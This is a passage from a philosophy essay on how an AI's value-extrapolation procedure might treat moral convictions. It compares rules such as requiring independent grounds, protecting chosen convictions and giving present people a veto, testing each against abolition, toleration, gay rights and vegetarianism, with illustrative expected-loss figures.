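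In "Why Idealize?" (2005), David Enoch asks what reason a subjectivist has to idealize at all. The obvious answer is that subjectivism gives terrible results without it. If a planter's actual attitudes settled what was valuable relative to him, his contempt for Africans would count as it stood. Enoch thinks this answer is ad hoc, because it adds a condition to the theory only to escape counterexamples. Each step of idealization also loosens the link between what is valuable and what actually moves people, which is one of the theory's main attractions.

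David Sobel, although a critic of full-information theories, replied in 2009 that subjectivists do have a reason to idealize. They care about a person's attitudes to things as they really are, and a misinformed person is reacting to something else. Alfred, who loves a robot he takes for a puppy, does not yet have an attitude to the robot as it is. Sobel's reply seems right about cases like Alfred's. It justifies telling the campaigner both that no punishment is coming and what happens below deck. It gives much less support to changes that go beyond information, such as making him more consistent or letting him think for a thousand years.

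If Enoch is right, people who idealize to avoid terrible results are already using moral judgments to choose their procedure. So they can't object in principle when someone else chooses a procedure using the judgment that slavery is wrong.

### Keeping what has an independent ground

A designer could instead keep the values that other reasons still support once the false premise is gone. Abolition stays under this rule, because enslaving people still takes away their liberty. The belief that God cursed Africans with slavery goes, along with anything that rested only on it. The rule doesn't favour present ideas over past ones or depend on who first had them.

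Independent grounds are often easier to find than the history of a movement suggests. By the end of the eighteenth century, the English philosopher Jeremy Bentham had called for the abolition of slavery and the separation of church and state, and had argued in unpublished writing for decriminalizing sex between men. He did not rely on divine punishment or on any theory about the origin of sexual orientation. He also thought that animals matter morally if they can suffer, a view that does not depend on reincarnation.

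In the same passage, Bentham also says that people may go on eating animals. He reasons that animals don't dread death long in advance, and that a butcher can give them a quicker death than they would have in nature. The woman who believed in rebirth had objected to killing any pig. If she adopts Bentham's reason instead, she will still object to cramped sheds, but perhaps not to a painless death after a pleasant life. A good independent reason can therefore support less than the false premise did.

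Removing a false belief can also broaden or strengthen a moral conclusion. Without the belief that atheists can't keep promises, Locke's case for toleration covers them too. Losing the belief in rebirth might strengthen the woman's objection to killing, since a pig that won't be reborn loses the only life it has.

It is hard to say how good the remaining reason must be. If any reason is enough, the planter can keep his support for slavery because it profits him. Requiring a reason that every careful thinker accepts would eliminate almost all values. It could eliminate people's equal worth, because philosophers still disagree about what that worth rests on if God did not make us equals. They may find a good answer in fifty years, but a designer who applied the strict test today would already have discarded equality. Subjectivists have a further problem because they define a good reason as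 one the person would accept after idealization. Checking for an independent reason therefore means running the same procedure again.

### Starting from present values

We could avoid this by starting from people as they are. The campaigner of 1790 already pities the captives, so we could idealize his values without asking why he does. Likewise, the woman now cares about pigs, and we wouldn't need to consider how she came to care.

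In his essay "Rescuing Conservatism", published posthumously in 2011, the socialist philosopher G. A. Cohen gave a different reason for favouring what already exists. He had used the same pencil eraser for decades and didn't want to replace it, even with a better one. He thought we should take a similar attitude to things that are valuable in themselves, such as a fine old building. We have a reason to keep this particular thing, and we would lose something by replacing it with a slightly better one, even if the total value went up. On this view, people who treat value as an amount to maximize don't really value the things that have it.

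Toleration might deserve this kind of loyalty. It consists of particular laws, habits and friendships between people of different religions, which took centuries to grow. If an idealization recommended a slightly better arrangement, Cohen's argument would give us a reason to keep the one we have. But the argument only applies to things that really are valuable. A slave-owning planter could feel the same attachment to his estate, and Cohen, who was an egalitarian, did not want to conserve injustice. To use his argument, we first have to know that slavery is unjust and toleration isn't. If an idealization found that toleration was never an advance, the argument could not defend it.

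Starting from present values also requires deciding whose values to include. Arbital defends starting with everyone now alive, partly because people with different values could agree on such a simple boundary. It argues against including other mammals because doing so might be a mistake, and because humans can still choose to protect animals if they would want that on reflection. It predicts that a fairly small number of people who strongly oppose cruelty would prevail, because few others would gain much from hurting animals in a world with very advanced AI. However, the opponents of cruelty would have to use some of their influence on this, leaving them less for other things.

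That may be fair between human beings, but it leaves animals depending on the goodwill of others, as enslaved people did when they had no seat in Parliament. Unlike animals, enslaved people could have spoken for themselves if they had been let in. The result also depends heavily on the starting population. In a community of Jains, whose religion forbids harming animals, nobody would need to defend vegetarianism, but in a town that lives on cattle ranching it might soon be rejected.

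### Protecting chosen convictions

Most people are more certain that slavery is wrong than they are about any philosophical theory. If a procedure for idealizing our values led to rejecting abolition, they would conclude that the procedure was faulty. So it seems natural to fix the conviction in advance, so the procedure can't overturn it.

One of Yudkowsky's correspondents asked for something like this, worried that an extrapolated majority might override inalienable rights. Yudkowsky answered that an AI could learn which rights are inalienable only from somebody's mind, and that whoever wrote them in would be ruling everyone who disagreed. He expects that an extrapolated humanity would choose to bind itself with a bill of rights. But he refuses to write one himself, because he thinks he would get at least three out of ten rights wrong.

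Suppose each of the ten rights has a 70 percent chance of being correct, which is a guess, and the chances are independent. Then the chance that all ten are correct is only about 3 percent. Even at 95 percent each, it is only about 60 percent. A designer who wants to protect convictions should therefore protect very few and word them narrowly. "Nobody may own another person" is much safer to protect than a full account of what employers owe their workers.

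We can estimate how sure of a conviction we should be before protecting it. Suppose a procedure has a 10 percent chance of wrongly dropping a right conviction and an 80 percent chance of correcting a wrong one. Suppose also that losing a right conviction and keeping a wrong one are equally bad, and count each as a loss of 1. If we are 95 percent sure of the conviction, the expected loss from leaving it unprotected is 0.95 × 0.10, or 0.095. Protecting it does harm only when it is wrong and the procedure would have corrected it, an expected loss of 0.05 × 0.80, or 0.04.

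| Chance that the conviction is right | Expected loss if unprotected | Expected loss if protected |
|---|---|---|
| 95% | 0.095 | 0.04 |
| 89% | 0.089 | 0.088 |
| 70% | 0.07 | 0.24 |

With these invented figures, protecting a conviction is worthwhile only if we are more than about 89 percent sure it is right. We would need to be surer if the procedure were better. If it dropped only 1 percent of right convictions and corrected 95 percent of wrong ones, the threshold would be about 99 percent.

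Unequal stakes can greatly reduce how confident we need to be in a conviction to protect it. If losing a right conviction is ten times as bad as keeping a wrong one, protection is worthwhile at any confidence above 44 percent. Abolition might well qualify, since an unnecessary ban on slavery costs some people money, while losing a necessary one deprives other people of their freedom. But a reader who thinks there is an even chance that killing animals for food is a grave wrong could argue in the same way for protecting vegetarianism. So could a seventeenth-century persecutor who believed that heretics drag their neighbours into hell, and stakes that high would let him justify protecting almost any conviction, however doubtful.

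An idealizing subjectivist thinks the procedure's output defines what is valuable, so they also have to explain how it could "wrongly" drop anything. They must answer that we might choose the wrong procedure or run the right one badly. Both mistakes are likely enough to make the calculation worth doing.

Yudkowsky has a useful test for anyone who wants to write their own convictions into an idealization. He imagines al-Qaeda programmers who are building a powerful AI and sincerely don't want to ruin the future, and asks what we would advise them to do. We wouldn't advise them to protect whatever they were surest of, because they would be very sure that women should obey men. So confidence alone can't be enough. We might add the condition that the people who have to live under a conviction must have had a real say in it. The planter's belief in slavery and the programmers' belief about women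 both clearly fail that condition.

Lukas Gloor, who has written a series of essays against moral realism, offers a less rigid form of protection. He places ways of reflecting on a scale from open-minded, where people keep learning and put off forming convictions, to conservative, where they guard some of their opinions against change. He doesn't think either extreme suits most people. Someone with few settled views or little exposure to the alternatives has much to gain from further reflection and little to lose. Someone with a firm conviction has more to lose, because the procedure's answer might depend on arbitrary choices in its design. Such a person could use reflection to settle the questions they are unsure about and leave the conviction alone.

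By 1790 the campaigner could reflect conservatively in this sense, guarding his belief that the captives matter while leaving open whether God exists and whether Parliament should compensate the owners. But Gloor's account fits the planter just as well, since the planter also has firm convictions and much to lose by reflecting. Gloor adds that people with different moral aims should cooperate and avoid underhanded tactics, which at least limits what they may do to one another. He also warns that people can think they have seen all the alternatives when they have seen only a small part of them.

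### Letting present people veto the result

We could wait to see the predicted outcome before deciding whether to go ahead, rather than fix values in advance. Yudkowsky considers appointing a Last Judge, someone tolerant and broad-minded who looks at that outcome and answers only yes or no. The judge can stop the process but can't change the outcome. If the judge could edit it, humanity would get the judge's values instead of its own.

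Someone who uses an off switch repeatedly can steer the outcome. If they keep rejecting results until one pleases them, they have chosen that result almost as surely as if they had written it. Choosing among three results takes about 1.6 bits of information, and choosing among sixteen takes 4. Yudkowsky would allow about three attempts, and he thinks a team that needed sixteen should rethink its whole approach.

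A veto can stop disasters that nobody foresaw, but it can also block improvements that shock the people who hold it. Yudkowsky uses the example of Americans in 1800 to ask whether the past should have a veto over the future. Many of them would have been appalled that federal law in 2000 forced every state to treat Black people as people. He thinks any future, however good, will contain something that horrifies us, because people's values will have improved. In Arbital's example, ancient Greeks who inspected their descendants' values would be horrified to find no glorious deaths in battle. But if they virtuously refused to look, they might miss a fault in their design that destroyed everyone.

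A veto can block most bad results, but it can also block many good ones. Suppose, for illustration, that 80 percent of the results a procedure might produce are good. A judge with a veto approves 70 percent of the good ones, rejecting the rest because they look too strange, and mistakenly approves 10 percent of the bad ones. Then 58 percent of all results pass, and nearly 97 percent of those are good. But more than half of the 42 percent that fail are also good.

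The harm done by a mistaken "no" depends on what people go back to. Stopping the process seems safe to someone comfortable with present arrangements, but for pigs today it would mean slaughterhouses stay open.

We might get better judgments by idealizing the judges. Arbital describes a scheme in which the project's contributors, once extrapolated, vote on the result for everyone. If they reject it, the AI tries again, leaving out the parts of people that would disregard everyone else's welfare if they had the power. If they reject that result too, the AI shuts down. Extrapolated judges should be less easily shocked by short skirts and interracial marriages. But they have been through the same kind of correction as everyone else, and may have lost the value the veto was supposed to protect. If the campaigner's corrected self no longer cares about the captives, he will approve a future with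 slavery. The uncorrected campaigner would veto it, but he might also veto a future without churches.

### Whether an idealized self has the last word

So far we have treated an idealized self as an authority that needs some restraint. Joe Carlsmith doubts that authority, and to illustrate why, he imagines a version of himself with a galaxy-sized brain, whose ideal world is full of intricate patterns of light bouncing off tiny mirrors. This being admits that the patterns probably aren't conscious and can't explain their appeal to a human mind, but insists that creating a world of happy puppies instead would be a terrible mistake. Carlsmith would agree if his own mind were enlarged in the same way, and he asks whether that settles anything for him now.

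To say that an idealization reveals a person's values, we would need to know which procedures reveal values and which change them. We could ask the person as they are now, but their views on this may conflict, and they might be wrong. We could ask the idealized person, but that is circular, like holding a vote to decide which voting system to use. The idealized person might also endorse a procedure that changed their values, just as a man brainwashed into loving paperclips would say that the brainwashing had shown him what matters.

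Carlsmith concludes that idealized selves are advisers. Some deserve a great deal of trust, but we choose whether to follow them, and in choosing we partly decide who to be. A friend of his was distressed that his idealized self might resemble Voldemort, the villain of the Harry Potter books. Carlsmith answers that the friend could reject that self, because the fact that he would become a villain under certain conditions is one more fact about him, and he can respond to it as he likes.

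This gives the campaigner a good answer to unwinding. Suppose an adviser tells him that his better-informed self would go home and forget about the slave trade. The campaigner should ask why. If the reason is that no punishment is coming, he should take that into account. But if the adviser can say only that the campaigner would stop caring about the captives, that tells him how he might change, and he is free to prefer to stay as he is.

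The woman who gave up meat can give the same answer, but unfortunately the planter can too. If his better-informed self would free his slaves, he can reject that self. Carlsmith leaves some room for calling the planter mistaken. When nearly all of a person's possible idealized selves agree on something, such as refusing to torture cats, Carlsmith thinks it would be a real mistake to ignore them, even if they disagree about much else. But if the planter's idealized selves were divided over slavery, Carlsmith's view would offer no neutral basis for correcting him, and other people would have to stop him for the sake of the enslaved.

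It is also of limited use to anyone designing a procedure for millions of people, because a designer has to choose some instructions before the process starts, whereas an individual can decide who to be along the way.

### Keeping the options open

Some recent writers would put off as much of that choice as possible. In "Viatopia" (2026), an essay for the research organization Forethought, William MacAskill proposes that once AI far exceeds human ability, society should aim for an intermediate condition from which it could reach a very good future, whatever that turns out to be. He compares society to a teenager who has no idea what to do in life but knows that a good education will help. Society could keep many futures possible, help people reflect on their values, and arrange public debate so that better arguments tend to win.

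Forethought's *How to Make the Future Better* (2025), also by MacAskill, recommends that major new laws and institutions expire unless renewed. It quotes Thomas Jefferson's opinion that every law naturally expires after 19 years. It also cites Intelsat, the international satellite network, whose founders began with interim agreements. Countries joined more readily because they could renegotiate, and permanent agreements came into force nine years later.

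MacAskill thinks expiry dates are especially useful where we don't yet know enough to decide well, as with the rights of AI systems. They would suit abolition much less. If Britain's emancipation Act of 1833 had needed renewal every 19 years, Parliament would have voted on it ten times by 2023. With a 95 percent chance of renewal each time, the Act would have had only a 60 percent chance of surviving all ten. A temporary rule makes sense for a conviction we are 70 percent sure of, because we expect to learn more, but when we are almost certain, each renewal adds risk and we learn very little from it.

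Wei Dai, a computer engineer who writes about the philosophy of AI, argued in a 2025 online discussion that we are still very far from knowing what we ought to value, so our priority should be to preserve the ability to act on the right answer once we find it. He trusts moral change only if careful philosophical reasoning supports it, because he suspects that most other change comes from people competing for status. By that standard, the way abolition came about is not evidence that it was right, and we would have to confirm that by argument afterwards. Another participant replied that intellectuals have often been the most eager to commit themselves to a rigid system of values, and that well-tested rules such as "don't kill people" are safer than an elaborate theory.

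Dai has also objected to MacAskill's plan on the grounds that people disagree strongly about which arguments are better, so they can't arrange for the better ones to win. They would first need an account of good reasoning that nearly everyone accepted, and nobody has one. This is a serious problem for any plan that relies on debate to settle moral questions, but less of a problem for a rule that people must not silence one another, since Proast and Locke could both have lived under that rule without agreeing about any argument.

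Keeping options open favours some of the values we have been discussing over others, because some mistakes are easier to reverse. Slavery is hard to reverse because it silences the people with most reason to object, and abolishing it can't give the dead their lives back. A country without slavery can still listen to somebody who wants to bring it back. The same reasoning favours toleration, since persecutors remove the people who might have shown them to be wrong.

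The reasoning that favours abolition also favours giving up meat, at least for a reader who can eat well without it and isn't sure whether animals' lives matter. People who stop for twenty years while they think about it can start again, but if they keep eating meat, nobody can bring back the animals they eat. A defender of farming could answer that if everyone stopped, most of those animals would never live, though whether that would be a loss is disputed. A reader who welcomes this reasoning for abolition but looks for an exception for meat should ask why they want one.

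### The four cases under each rule

The rules agree more often about abolition than about the other values, and they agree least about vegetarianism.

| Rule | Abolition | Toleration | Gay rights | Vegetarianism based on rebirth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept the correction | Probably stays, though the order of corrections may matter | Stays, and grows to include atheists | Probably stays if people learn that what isn't genetic needn't be a choice | Uncertain |
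| Require an independent ground | Stays: slavery robs and hurts people | Stays: rulers are fallible | Stays: gay people do no wrong | Partly stays: animals suffer, but this may not rule out painless killing |
| Start from present values | Stays almost everywhere | Depends on the country | Depends heavily on the country | Stays with those who already hold it |
| Protect chosen convictions | Stays on nearly everyone's list | Stays on many lists | Stays on some lists and would be banned by others | Stays on few lists |
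| Allow a veto | Safe now, doubtful in 1800 | Safe where several religions share power | Safe in some countries, at risk in a worldwide vote | Meat-eaters could block it |

Gay rights do better under a procedure that examines people's reasons than under one that counts their views. Dozens of countries still punish gay sex, so a procedure that starts with the views of everyone alive, or gives everyone a veto, includes many opponents. Many of them rely on religious beliefs that can't all be true, or on the false belief that gay people recruit children. Correcting these errors might help gay rights more than correcting the claim that people are born gay would harm them. If a designer protected today's convictions before correcting any errors, some of the protected convictions would be hostile to gay rights.

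For toleration, the most useful protection is one that people of different religions could all accept. A Catholic and a Muslim might each want the procedure to protect their own religion, but neither would want the other to choose what it protects. So each has a reason to settle for a rule that forbids rulers to punish either of them for their religion. Yudkowsky applies the same test in his example of programmers from al-Qaeda.

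We can also apply that test to the woman who believes in rebirth. If she designed the procedure and was 95 percent sure that eating meat is wrong, the break-even calculation would favor protecting that conviction, and everyone would have to stop eating meat. Most readers would object that they had no say, and they would be right under our earlier condition that people must have a say in the convictions they live under. But the pigs have had no say in being eaten either, and they have much more at stake than the people who would have to stop eating them.

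A reader who is 95 percent sure that slavery is wrong and only 60 percent sure that eating meat is wrong can reasonably protect only the first conviction, if the stakes are equal. But the difference in confidence should come from the reasons for each conviction. Some of it can, because enslaved people said that they wanted to be free, while we have to infer what matters to a pig from its behaviour and its brain. But some of the difference may come from having eaten meat since childhood, and plenty of people in 1780 were just as comfortable eating sugar that enslaved people had produced.
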